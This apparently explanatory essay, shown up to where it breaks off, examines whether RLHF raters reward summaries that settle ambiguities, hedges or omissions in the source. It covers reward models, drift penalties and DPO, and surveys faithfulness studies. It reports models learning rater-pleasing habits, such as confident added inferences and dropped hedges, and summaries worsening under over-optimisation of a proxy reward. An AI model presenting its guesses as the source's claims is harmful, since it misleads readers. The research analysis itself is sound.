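# Do human raters reward summaries that settle what the source leaves open?

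## How summaries are rated and how ratings become training

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can condense a long text into a few sentences or answer questions about it. Their developers tune them partly on human ratings. People compare two outputs for the same request and choose the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those chosen. The model picks up whatever its raters reward, including habits nobody intended to encourage. One suspected habit is writing summaries that settle what the source text leaves open.

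In an invented example, Dana writes to Sam, "I can't keep doing both jobs." Sam answers, "Then let's talk before Friday." A model writes two summaries of the exchange. Summary A reads, "Dana is threatening to quit, and Sam wants to talk before Friday." Summary B reads, "Dana can't keep doing both jobs, and Sam proposes a talk before Friday." A rater has to choose between them, with forty more pairs to get through that afternoon.

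Summary A lets the reader see immediately why the messages matter, while summary B is hardly shorter than the messages and leaves the reader to work that out. But summary A includes a threat that Dana didn't make. Dana may be asking for help or hoping to pass one job to a colleague, and nothing in the messages shows whether Sam is a manager, a business partner or a spouse. A rater who checks summary A against the messages will probably notice that the threat was added, but one who reads the summaries first and then skims the messages may read the threat into them.

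In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) report a similar pair of summaries that split real raters. Four chose a summary that gave a bride doubts she had never stated about trying on wedding dresses, and three chose an accurate one. But the accurate summary missed the gist of her post, and the researchers had picked the pair to show that accuracy and coverage can diverge, so the vote is weak evidence that raters liked the added doubts.

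### Faithfulness and factuality

*FEQA* (2020), a paper on automatic checks of summaries, defines abstractive summarization as rephrasing important content into brief statements. This ranges from lightly editing one sentence to condensing several in new words. An extractive summarizer copies sentences from the source, so its output is largely faithful. Rephrasing can introduce factual errors, which according to *FEQA* become more frequent as summary sentences overlap less with the source.

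A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source text, and factual if it agrees with the world. If a newspaper article gives the wrong date for a battle, a faithful summary repeats the error and so is not factual. A summary can also be factual without being faithful, which matters more here. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a BBC article that covered a London mayoral election without mentioning the year. One model's summary placed the election in 2016, as did the journalist's own summary. The year was correct, but the researchers still counted it as a hallucination, their word for any stretch of a summary that the source does not support.

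If Dana had told Sam in another conversation to expect a resignation, Summary A would likewise be factual but unfaithful, because no reader could have learned of the threat from the two messages.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters if a summary adds true information that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus, but were willing to accept additions that improve the summary and fit both the document and background knowledge. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter rule, placing summarization among tasks whose output should contain no information absent from the input. Rewarding a true addition is a mistake under the strict rule but may be correct under the lenient one. Neither rule forbids all inference. Maynez and colleagues exempted paraphrases and anything a reader can infer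 from the document, so the hard cases depend on what counts as inferable.

An open question is something a reader may want to know that the source does not settle, because it is ambiguous, hedged, conflicting or silent. A summary resolves an open question when it states one answer as though the source gave it. For example, whether Dana intends to leave is an open question, and summary A resolves it.

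### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training normally starts with a language model trained to predict the next word of web text. Such a model can supply many facts but is awkward to use. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave a large untuned model the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied the right name, then continued with unrelated fragments of internet text.

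In supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to a range of requests, and developers train the model to reproduce them. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage. For summarization, the training examples are texts paired with summaries that people wrote, and those summaries can already settle what the source leaves open. The BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied were the journalists' own introductory sentences, which often included true information that the rest of the article lacked. A model trained on such pairs learns to add information missing from the source before raters compare any summaries.

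In the next stage, preference comparison, the fine-tuned model writes two or more outputs for the same input, and a rater chooses between them or ranks them. Developers use comparisons because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*, people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. The design of the rating form affects the data. Some forms allow a tie, but the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its model Claude did not, so a rater who found two summaries equally good still had to favor one. Most developers then reduce the rating to a winner and a loser, which discards the rater's reason. Developers seldom publish their instructions to raters, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether anyone asked the raters to mark down unsupported statements.

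Human raters are too slow to judge every output a model produces during training, and a second model, the reward model, stands in for them. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a source and a summary into a single number. Developers fit it to the comparisons with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives summary A the score a and summary B the score b, the formula puts the chance that a rater prefers A at

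P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers summary A depends only on the gap between the two summaries' scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If A leads by 0.4, it is about 60 per cent, rising to 75 per cent for a lead of 1.1 and 95 per cent for a lead of 3.

For each comparison, fitting penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the winner. Say the reward model scores summary A at 0.2 and summary B at 0.8, which gives A a 35 per cent chance of winning. The penalty is 0.44 if the rater picks B and 1.04 if the rater picks A. If A wins, training adjusts the reward model so that A's score rises relative to B's. One comparison provides very little information about why A won, but over tens of thousands of comparisons,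 any feature that appears more often in winners than in losers tends to raise a summary's score, provided the reward model can detect it.

The formula assumes that each summary has one underlying strength and that raters' choices are noisy readings of it. Lambert calls this a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". The one number combines many things, including accuracy, length, tone, format and the rater's own taste, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. With hypothetical figures, summary A might gain 0.9 for being vivid and lose 0.5 for the threat that Dana never made. It would still lead by 0.4 and win six comparisons in ten, even though the raters as a group disliked the invented threat.

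The last step is reinforcement learning, which gives the whole procedure its usual name, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely in future. The score applies to the whole output, so nothing in it marks which phrase earned the points. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and the quantity they maximise is

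average score − β × drift

For a single summary, the drift is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the starting model. The average drift over the current model's outputs is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The developer chooses β. A summary that has become ten times more likely than it was at the start loses 0.12 points when β is 0.05 and 1.15 points when β is 0.5. OpenAI's 2020 summarization work used 0.05.

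The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only for outputs like those it was fitted on. OpenAI describes the reward model as "only a proxy for human preferences", and has found that optimizing too hard against it eventually makes summaries worse. The penalty limits that kind of damage, but it does not stop a model from learning a preference the raters really had, such as the preference for longer summaries that OpenAI's models learned.

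Later, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that achieves a similar result without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO replaces the reward score in the Bradley–Terry formula with β times the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. Training on the comparisons then directly raises the likelihood of winners relative to losers.

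Preference training is now one stage among several. Lambert describes current recipes that combine it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, still uses about a million preference pairs, and DeepSeek used reward models for general preferences in the final stage of training its R1 model. Summaries have no answer key, so they are among the outputs that human preference, or a model's imitation of it, can still shape most.

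### The worry in five premises

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, write that preference datasets often overlook factuality even when raters were told to consider it, because a rater's overall verdict mixes trade-offs between qualities with personal bias and occasional misunderstanding. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, write that a summary people prefer may still contain hallucinations. Both papers rely on the same earlier study, by Hosking and colleagues, so they are not two independent findings. Both also concern factual errors in general, and neither team measured what raters do when a summary resolves a question the source leaves open.

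The worry about open questions is more specific and needs more to be true. It has five premises:

1. Language models often resolve open questions when they summarize a source or answer from it.
2. Raters often overlook this.
3. When raters compare two outputs, they prefer the one that resolves the question.
4. Reward models learn that preference.
5. Training on those reward models, or on the comparisons directly, makes the habit more common.

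Each premise can be false even if the others are true. If models seldom settle questions that the source leaves open, raters have few summaries that do so to reward, whatever they prefer.

Overlooking an unsupported statement and preferring it also have different effects on training. Raters who merely overlook such statements choose summaries containing them about as often as they reject them, so training on their comparisons doesn't push the model either way. The model is pushed toward such statements only if raters prefer the resolved answer itself or something that tends to come with it, such as vivid or confident wording. Raters can also have this preference without overlooking anything. A rater may notice that Dana never mentioned quitting and still choose summary A because it is clearer or because the guess seems a good one.

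A reward model may miss a preference that raters have if the preference is weak or if the comparisons include few sources that leave anything open. It may also learn a cruder pattern, such as scoring confident wording higher wherever it occurs. Even if the reward model scores resolved answers higher, the language model trained with it will not necessarily give more of them. The drift penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, other training stages may push the opposite way, and the size of the effect depends on β and on how strong the original preference was.

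The following sections first examine what a source can leave open and when settling it is unfaithful, then test the premises in the order given.

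## What a source can leave open, and when settling it is unfaithful

Dana's message leaves a question open because Dana never mentions a plan. Other sources leave questions open because a sentence is clumsy, or because the writer hedges or deliberately leaves something out. The kind of gap affects how easily a summarizer can fill it by accident and whether there is a right answer to find.

### Kinds of open question

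Sometimes a sentence has two readings. In the invented sentence "The minister met the chairman after he resigned", either person could have resigned. A summary that mentions "the former chairman" includes only one of these readings. The writer presumably knew who resigned, so there is a right answer, but the reader can't get it from the sentence.

A source may also report two things without stating how they are connected. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, give the example of a city report that describes a downtown parking shortage in one section and plans for a new garage in another. The summary states that the city is building the garage because of the shortage. That is probably true, but the report never gives the reason, and a reader can easily miss one added "because" in an otherwise accurate sentence. The threat in summary A fills the same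 kind of gap by supplying a motive for Dana's message.

In fiction, the author may withhold an answer on purpose. At the end of the film *Inception*, the main character spins a top that will fall if he is in the real world and keep spinning if he is inside someone's mind. The credits roll before the audience finds out which. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that a summary offers an interpretation if it states that the top is about to fall and that he is therefore back in reality. Unlike in the chairman's case, there is no hidden fact for the summary to get right.

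Hedged claims are different because the source gives an answer but marks it as uncertain. A doctor's note of "possible pneumonia" leaves open whether the patient has pneumonia. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), which tests how well language models preserve uncertainty when they rewrite clinical text, identifies turning a hedged claim into a certain one as the most clinically concerning distortion.

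A summary can lose a hedge by dropping the word, replacing "possible" with "likely", or leaving out whose opinion it was. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for judging summaries, with a separate question for each of these. A summary can also keep the hedging word and still lose the uncertainty. In another example from Koupaee and colleagues, an expert at a conference describes a hypothetical attack on the power grid purely to illustrate a worst case. The summary presents this as a warning that cyberattacks could leave millions without power for weeks, keeping "could" but omitting that the scenario was hypothetical.

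Statements in a source may conflict. In one news report, Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave Turkish airspace, and Russia insists that the jet was in Syrian airspace when it was hit. A summary can report both claims, or it can settle the dispute by stating one of them as fact. Two of the main datasets on unfaithful summaries offer little evidence about sources that contradict themselves, because their makers removed such passages. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, attributed many of the contradictions to noise from how the passages were assembled. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, took their passages from FaithBench and filtered them again.

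Finally, a source may leave something out, as when Dana and Sam never say whether Sam is Dana's manager. Every text leaves out almost everything, so an omission counts as an open question only where a reader may want the answer.

Whether a question is open also depends on what the reader already knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) applies this idea to language models, treating a question's ambiguity as relative to the model that answers it. It finds that larger, more capable models tend to produce more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question. A model that finds several valid answers but gives only one has chosen an interpretation, while a weaker model may give the same answer because it found no other. The paper studies ambiguous questions, not summaries, but the same could happen in a summary, and a rater who sees only the output could not tell the two cases apart.

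### What a summary can do with an open question

A summary can handle the question Dana's message leaves open in four ways. It can keep the question open, as summary B does by repeating that Dana can't keep doing both jobs. It can list the readings: "Dana may want help or may be thinking of quitting." It can omit the question: "Sam proposes a talk before Friday." Or it can settle the question, as summary A does.

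Listing the readings takes more words than the other options. A rater who applies a very strict rule could also mark the list down as unsupported because neither reading appears in the messages, even though the word "may" makes clear that both are guesses.

Leaving out details usually doesn't make a summary unfaithful. Under the guidelines for human annotators in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a summary sentence remains consistent with its source if it omits some or all of the specific details. But omitting a qualification changes the claim that remains. If the source describes a patient's pneumonia as possible, a summary that never mentions pneumonia makes no claim about it, while one that drops only the word "possible" states that the patient has it.

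*Possible or Definite?* measures the two separately. It first calculates the share of hedged findings that the rewritten text mentions at all, then the share of those mentioned that keep the same level of uncertainty. If a note contains ten hedged diagnoses and the rewritten version mentions eight, six of them with the original hedge, the first score is 80% and the second is 75%. Both scores are necessary because a model could get a perfect second score by mentioning a single diagnosis and hedging it correctly.

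### When the summary is the ambiguous text

In all these cases the gap is in the source, but a summary can also introduce an ambiguity of its own. One article in the dataset of Ding and colleagues describes a chemical plant planned for the Chinese city of Xiamen. Pollution worries provoked a backlash in 2007, and the local government then moved the plant elsewhere. A summary states that the plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move. The summary made a clear source ambiguous, which is roughly the opposite of settling an open question.

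Studies of "ambiguity" in summaries often count both problems together. Subbiah and colleagues worked with 32 amateur short stories from Reddit and 96 summaries of them by GPT and Claude models. Two of the researchers read through cases where annotators had disagreed about whether a sentence was faithful, and sorted the reasons into four types:

- **Wording:** the summary uses a word or phrase that overlaps in meaning with the story's own but also allows other interpretations.
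- **Detail:** the summary assumes a very minor detail that the story does not state.
- **Causation:** the summary skips important steps in how an event came about.
- **Explicit:** the summary spells out something that the story only implies or deliberately leaves ambiguous.

To check that these types cause disagreement, the researchers had a model rewrite some claims to add an ambiguity and others to remove one. Three annotators then judged whether each claim was faithful. All three agreed on 56% of the claims written to be clear, but only 27% of those written to be ambiguous.

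Of the four types, the explicit type is the closest to resolving an open question. To produce examples of it, the researchers told the model to add an interpretation of the story and state it as definite, not as a possibility. It was the rarest type in the summaries they studied, while wording was the most common. This is some evidence that models don't often resolve open questions, but the detail type also involves resolving, since a summary that assumes an unstated detail answers a question the story leaves open. The causation type mostly involves leaving out what the story makes clear. Resolving is therefore more common in these summaries than the frequency of the explicit type alone suggests, though the four categories don't show how much more common.

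The problem also occurs with summaries written by people. Graduate students wrote 15 summaries of stories from the same collection, and annotators agreed unanimously on 76% of the students' claims and 73% of the models', a difference that could be due to chance.

The results for meetings differ from those for stories. Koupaee and colleagues had professional linguists examine 770 sentences from meeting summaries. A sentence counted as ambiguous if it had more than one plausible interpretation given the source, and those interpretations led to opposite verdicts on its faithfulness. By that standard, 131 sentences (17%) were ambiguous. The linguists' agreement was initially about 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to about 0.73 only after two experts had reviewed every case.

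The team sorted the sentences into 16 types in three main groups, plus a remainder. Implicit reasoning covers conclusions that a reader cannot trace directly to the source. Meaning covers vague words, words with two senses and sentences with two possible structures. Context covers statements taken out of context, like the hypothetical cyberattack, and separate matters combined into one. The paper gives the groups' shares as 29%, 29% and 34%. But in its counts by type, implicit reasoning accounts for 60 of 155 labels, or 39%. Nearly all of those are logical deductions (29) or common-sense inferences (30).

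On either count, unstated inference accounts for a large part of the problem in meeting summaries, whereas making things explicit accounted for the smallest part in stories. The definitions explain some of this gap. The explicit type covers what an author implied or withheld on purpose, while people in meetings leave things unsaid for no particular reason, and a summary that fills in the missing step is classed as implicit reasoning. Such steps are often sound. In one of the paper's examples, a source announces a street festival on 2 and 3 February, and the summary reports that some streets will be closed on those days. Under the linguists' instructions, this still counts as ambiguous, because someone checking the summary would not find the closures in the source.

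### A definition in logic

Ding and colleagues set out to define more exactly which inferences a summary may make. Their dataset, VeriGray, labels each summary sentence (s) by how it logically relates to the source document (D) and to knowledge of the outside world (E). D ⊨ s means that D entails s, so if everything in D is true, s must be true. D ⊭ s means that D does not entail s, and ¬s is the denial of s.

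| Label | Condition | In words | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and each event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D | The document states it, perhaps in other words | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but s is not explicitly supported | It follows from the document, which does not state it | 13% |
| Out-dependent | D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s | It follows only with the help of outside knowledge | 9% |
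| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s | Nothing establishes it and the document does not rule it out | 12% |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The document rules it out | about 3% |

Another VeriGray label, "ambiguous", applies only when the wording of the sentence or the document has several readings that would earn different labels. Fewer than 1% of sentences received it. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 17% in the meeting summaries, because the two teams use the word differently. VeriGray puts most questionable inferences under other labels.

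VeriGray treats knowledge of language as part of every document, not as part of E. This knowledge includes pragmatics, the conventions by which people communicate more than their words literally mean. So if someone answers an invitation with "I have to work", the refusal is arguably already part of the document.

The definitions work well on an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. It reports that in 1963 he became the youngest person yet to wear a green jacket, and that he had six by 1986. A model's summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. The article entails this only when combined with the fact that the Masters winner receives a green jacket, so the sentence is out-dependent. A golf fan would see no gap in the article, but other readers would have to look up what the jacket means.

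Dana's supposed threat is fabricated. The messages neither entail it nor rule it out, and general knowledge doesn't settle the question. Even if Dana resigned a week later, that would not show that these messages contained a threat. A private conversation between Dana and Sam would not make the sentence out-dependent either, because annotators could use that label only if they cited a reliable public source for the sentence.

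One story that Subbiah and colleagues used is harder to label. It describes an abduction by one or more "strange figure(s)", whom the summary calls aliens. Many readers find that reasonable, but others object that the story never identifies the figures. Strictly, the summary's sentence is fabricated, since strange figures need not be aliens. But an annotator could call it implicitly supported, because the story communicates "aliens" through familiar storytelling conventions, or ambiguous, because the story has two readings. VeriGray applied its labels to passages from summarization and fact-checking datasets, where writers seldom create this kind of uncertainty on purpose.

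The bigger limitation is that entailment is all or nothing. "Dana is threatening to quit" and "Dana is moving to Peru" both count as fabricated, although only the first is a plausible guess. A rater is far more likely to accept the plausible guess, so a study of what raters reward would need to separate the two. Some researchers use a separate label, circumstantial inference, for plausible conclusions drawn from hints.

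VeriGray's instructions to models acting as detectors allow a summary to be less certain than the document, but treat a more certain claim as fabricated. The human annotators also followed a rule about reported claims. A summary may state a claim with confidence if the document names its source, but must convey uncertainty if the source is anonymous. This rule borrows from the way people read academic papers. It fits the dispute over the jet badly because Turkey and Russia are both named sources, so a summary could state either side's claim as fact.

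The dataset contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, each labelled by one of two graduate students and reviewed by the other. About 6% of the sentences by OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, were labelled fabricated or contradicting, compared with 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A further 16% of GPT-5's sentences were debatable, labelled either out-dependent or ambiguous. These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary texts, because the passages came from FaithBench, whose makers chose passages that automatic detectors disagreed about. None of the labels is specific to sentences that settle what the source leaves open. The fabricated class also includes simple factual mix-ups, such as a summary that says one golfer tied a record with two holes-in-one, when the whole field tied it with five that day.

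### Additions that readers accept

FaithBench itself uses a looser scheme that takes account of how readers react and divides hallucinations into three types. A questionable hallucination is one that people may disagree about calling a hallucination, such as rounding a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours". A benign one is clearly unsupported by the source, but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning backs it up, so a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome. An unwanted one is clearly unsupported and lacks that backing.

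When a passage gives figures on where a university's students come from, a summary that calls the student body diverse makes a reasonable inference, which is benign. Changing "The Earth was believed flat" to "The Earth was flat" drops a hedge, which is unwanted.

The boundary between benign and unwanted was hard to apply. One passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases in China and elsewhere as of 22 February 2020, and a summary calls them cases of "the disease". The annotators marked this as unwanted because the passage does not specify a disease, although almost any reader would have known what the cases were. Another passage discusses *Finding Dory*, its directors and its screenplay without calling it a film, but the annotators marked a summary that called it a film as benign. Agreement among the annotators was 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted labels, again on a scale where 1 is perfect.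 It fell to 0.58 when consistent and benign were grouped and questionable and unwanted were kept separate.

In VeriGray, Ding and colleagues criticise FaithBench's two middle labels as too subjective to apply consistently, and they relabel several cases. In one of them, the summary says Turkey claims that the jet ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace. FaithBench's annotators all marked this summary as unwanted, but Ding and colleagues called it ambiguous because the label depends on what "its airspace" refers to in the article. That seems generous to the summary, because few people following the news would have thought Turkey was ordering a jet out of Syria's airspace. Koupaee and colleagues told their linguists to ignore extremely implausible readings, and FaithBench's original label looks better under that rule.

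FaithBench's definition of "benign" also makes it hard to test whether raters reward unfaithful summaries, because the definition depends partly on readers' approval. If an addition counts as harmless because readers welcome it, then the finding that readers welcome harmless additions would be true by definition. VeriGray's definitions are narrower, but they are more useful for this test because they do not depend on what readers like.

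### Whether resolving can be legitimate

People leave out what they expect their listeners to know or work out, so a summary limited to the literal words would often miss what the speaker meant. Professional interpreters make such meanings explicit as part of their job. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025), which draws lessons for translation software from research on human interpreters, gives the example of someone who is asked whether they are coming to a party and replies, "I have to work." The interpreter may render this as "No, I have to work." The added "no" misleads nobody, and without it a listener from another culture might miss the refusal.

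Readers also use summaries to learn the point of a text, which the text often only implies. A student who asks what a story is about, for example, may find "aliens" more useful than "strange figures". Bao and colleagues note that users often value what models add through reasoning and background knowledge. Subbiah and colleagues say that spelling out what a story implies may be acceptable if the summary is meant to include interpretation, but they regard the other three types of ambiguity as always undesirable.

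The case against settling an ambiguity starts with what the reader loses. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls it "ambiguity collapse" when a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out its meaning. The paper's main examples are contested terms such as "qualified" in hiring or "hate speech" in content moderation. It does not study summaries specifically, and it sets aside words that have one clearly correct sense in context. It is a conceptual paper and does not measure how often the harms it describes occur.

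Several of those harms would still apply to summaries. A reader who gets one interpretation may never learn that there were others. The choice may depend on a value judgment that the answer presents as neutral fact. The paper also describes a tutoring chatbot that was asked about the green light in *The Great Gatsby*, a famously open symbol, and stated what it represents, which left the student nothing to puzzle over. And if a model translates a deliberately ambiguous phrase into one meaning and later editions copy it, readers of the translation may never encounter the original ambiguity.

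Human summarizers settle ambiguities too, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for special concern about models. A single model answers an enormous number of people, so any habit it has spreads widely. Users may take its polished answers as final, whereas a friend's opinion would start a discussion. And when a court or medical body settles the meaning of a term, it usually gives reasons that others can challenge, but a chatbot seldom does. The second reason is the least secure, and the authors say only that people are "perhaps more likely" to treat human answers as material for their own thinking.

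The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful, and *Toward Machine Interpreting* treats conveying a speaker's uncertainty as one of an interpreter's tasks. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a summary has to state its inference as though the source had made it. "Dana can't keep doing both jobs and may be thinking of quitting" gives the reader the likely point and marks it as a guess, which leaves little excuse for summary A. But hedging every inference would make a summary tiresome to read, and "I have to work, which may mean no" makes a plain refusal sound doubtful, which is also a certainty distortion.

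Instructions for judging faithfulness differ mainly in how they treat the cases in between. The annotator guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation* accept reasonable implications and logical conclusions if the original meaning explicitly supports them. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a stricter prompt to judge summaries sentence by sentence. It accepts only what the source directly supports or trivially entails, and it counts doubtful sentences as unfaithful. Both standards would accept a plain paraphrase, and both should reject Dana's threat. They could easily give different verdicts on the street closures, which are a reasonable conclusion but hardly a trivial one.

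A workable test is whether a careful reader, with the background that the source takes for granted, could reasonably answer the question differently. If so, stating one answer as the source's own is unfaithful, however likely that answer is. Otherwise, the summary may state the answer. By this test, a summary may state the party guest's refusal, and also the six Masters titles if the article was written for golf fans. It may not settle the cases of the aliens or Dana's threat. Nor may it say why the city built the parking garage, though this case is closer. Most readers would guess that parking was short, but a city might also build a garage to replace an old one or to please a developer. A rater with forty pairs to compare would probably accept the summary's "because".

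## How often model summaries add a reading or drop a hedge

The first premise concerns how often models write an unsupported "because", since raters can accept one only if a model writes it. The most direct count comes from *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton, 2024), which had GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller open model, summarize everyday conversations much like Dana and Sam's. The conversations came from two standard collections. SAMSum contains short chats that linguists invented, and DialogSum contains real spoken conversations.

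### Guesses in everyday conversations

Two linguists working as fact-checkers compared each summary with its dialogue. They marked the shortest stretches of text that misrepresented the dialogue or added something it did not support. They were told not to mark common knowledge or logical inferences. One of the researchers, also a linguist, then sorted the marked stretches by type.

About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency. Of the errors that GPT-4 and Alpaca made, about 38% were circumstantial inferences, which are plausible guesses from hints. For BART, an older and smaller model trained specifically to summarize, the share was 1%.

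In one dialogue, Greg tells Betsy that he has to stay late at work. Betsy asks, "What about Johnny?" and later reminds Greg that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary mentions "their son Johnny", but neither of them says whose child Johnny is. He could be Greg's son from an earlier marriage or a grandson they look after. Most readers would also guess that he is their son, since Greg calls Betsy "honey" and the two share the kindergarten run.

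In another dialogue, Peyton has been asking Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary says Peyton is Cameron's daughter. This guess is weaker, because Peyton could just as well be Cameron's partner. In the first dialogue, one adult calls another "honey." A careful reader could easily answer differently about Peyton, so the summary is unfaithful, though the case of Johnny is harder to judge.

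Ramprasad and colleagues trace these guesses to what speakers leave unsaid. A father, for example, has no reason to tell his daughter that she is his daughter, so a model summarizing their conversation has to guess at the relationship or leave it vague. The researchers count such guesses as errors but argue that they can be reasonable, and sometimes useful, in casual chat. They worry more about a model that infers diabetes from talk about blood sugar when summarizing a doctor's appointment. The model is making the same kind of inference, but a wrong guess here could affect the patient's treatment.

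The newer models guessed more than the older ones, though they also wrote longer summaries, which gave them more room to guess. Guesses rose from 1% to 38% of errors. Part of that rise could come from other errors becoming rarer, and logical errors did fall from over half of the older models' errors to about 17% of the newer models'. But if the newer models had guessed no more than the older ones, all other errors would have had to become about sixty times rarer to produce the full rise, and Alpaca's summaries were inconsistent more often than BART's.

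The study does not report what share of GPT-4's summaries contained a circumstantial inference. A crude estimate for this June 2023 model is about 9%, assuming that its errors had the same mix as the two models' errors combined and that each faulty summary had one error.

### Newer counts

Later studies cover much newer models but seldom separate guesses from other errors. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 28 models on 1,800 conversations, including 300 from SAMSum and DialogSum. A separate model split each summary into single facts and checked each one against the conversation. By this check, 93.1% of the facts in GPT-5's summaries of everyday chats were supported, compared with 98.2% for meetings. Nearly all the models scored worst on everyday chats, even though these were the shortest conversations.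 This fits the explanation that friends and relatives leave more unsaid, but the study did not sort the errors by type.

The 7% figure also does not show that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4. If 7% of facts lack support, a summary with ten facts contains 0.7 unsupported facts on average, which could easily affect more than 23% of summaries. However, some of the 7% are probably false alarms, because the checking model scored 0.87 against human labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Models that reason at length before answering were no more faithful. The reasoning version of one large Qwen model scored 93.9% overall, compared with 95.3% for the ordinary version.

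*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this behaviour, though it covers answers about meetings, not summaries. The researchers built a system that learns which kinds of question a meeting assistant handles badly and then asks more questions of those kinds. Among 1,049 poor answers from three OpenAI models, the largest category was "overconfident paraphrase", at 27.3%. Assigning answers to the wrong speaker accounted for another 16%.

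These percentages are shares of failures that the researchers deliberately searched for. GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of the three models, gave a poor answer to 5.2% of the questions, and some of those answers were merely incomplete. Ordinary questions would probably produce fewer failures, because in a test on five transcripts, the full system found failures at a rate of 7.1%, compared with 2.9% for randomly picked question types.

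However, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that reviewers found no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers each from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about cancer research papers. With 75 answers per model, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The questions also asked for specific information from carefully written papers, so the models had less to guess than they would when summarizing a chat between relatives.

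Summaries of medical sources can still be unfaithful. *Faithful by Design* (2026) reports scores for 51 model-written outputs about clinical trials, on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims had the lowest average score of six categories, at 1.55. One annotator gave all the scores, so the result depends heavily on how strict that person was.

Better error categories would help only if they separated the relevant errors. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a recent scheme for dialogue summaries, puts exaggeration, misread ambiguous phrases and questions rewritten as statements in the same class as any other change to what the speakers said. A count of that class therefore does not measure how often a model settled an open question.

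### Dropping a hedge is a different act

The circumstantial inferences are claims that the summary adds. A summary can also keep the source's claim but remove the doubt, as when it turns "possible pneumonia" into pneumonia. GPT-4 added a claim when it called Johnny "their son", because Greg and Betsy never discussed whether he was.

A checker can look for a lost hedge by taking each "possible" in the source and seeing whether the summary kept it. This doesn't work for an added reading, which has no matching word in the source. Restoring "possible" fixes a lost hedge, but an added reading has to be deleted or marked as the summarizer's own guess.

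Either error can occur alone, or both can occur in the same sentence. "Johnny may be their son" adds a reading but hedges it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of both errors. A radiology report lists chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, as one of several possible explanations for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. The small model Qwen3 8B rewrote the sentence to say that the disease was the cause, which dropped the hedge and chose one diagnosis from the list.

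### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues studied certainty distortion, a change in how certain a claim sounds after a model rewrites it. If c is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change for one rewrite is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than its source, and a negative δ means it sounds less certain. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. If 30 of 100 rewrites sound more certain and 15 sound less certain, the rate is 45%, and the model raises certainty twice as often as it lowers it.

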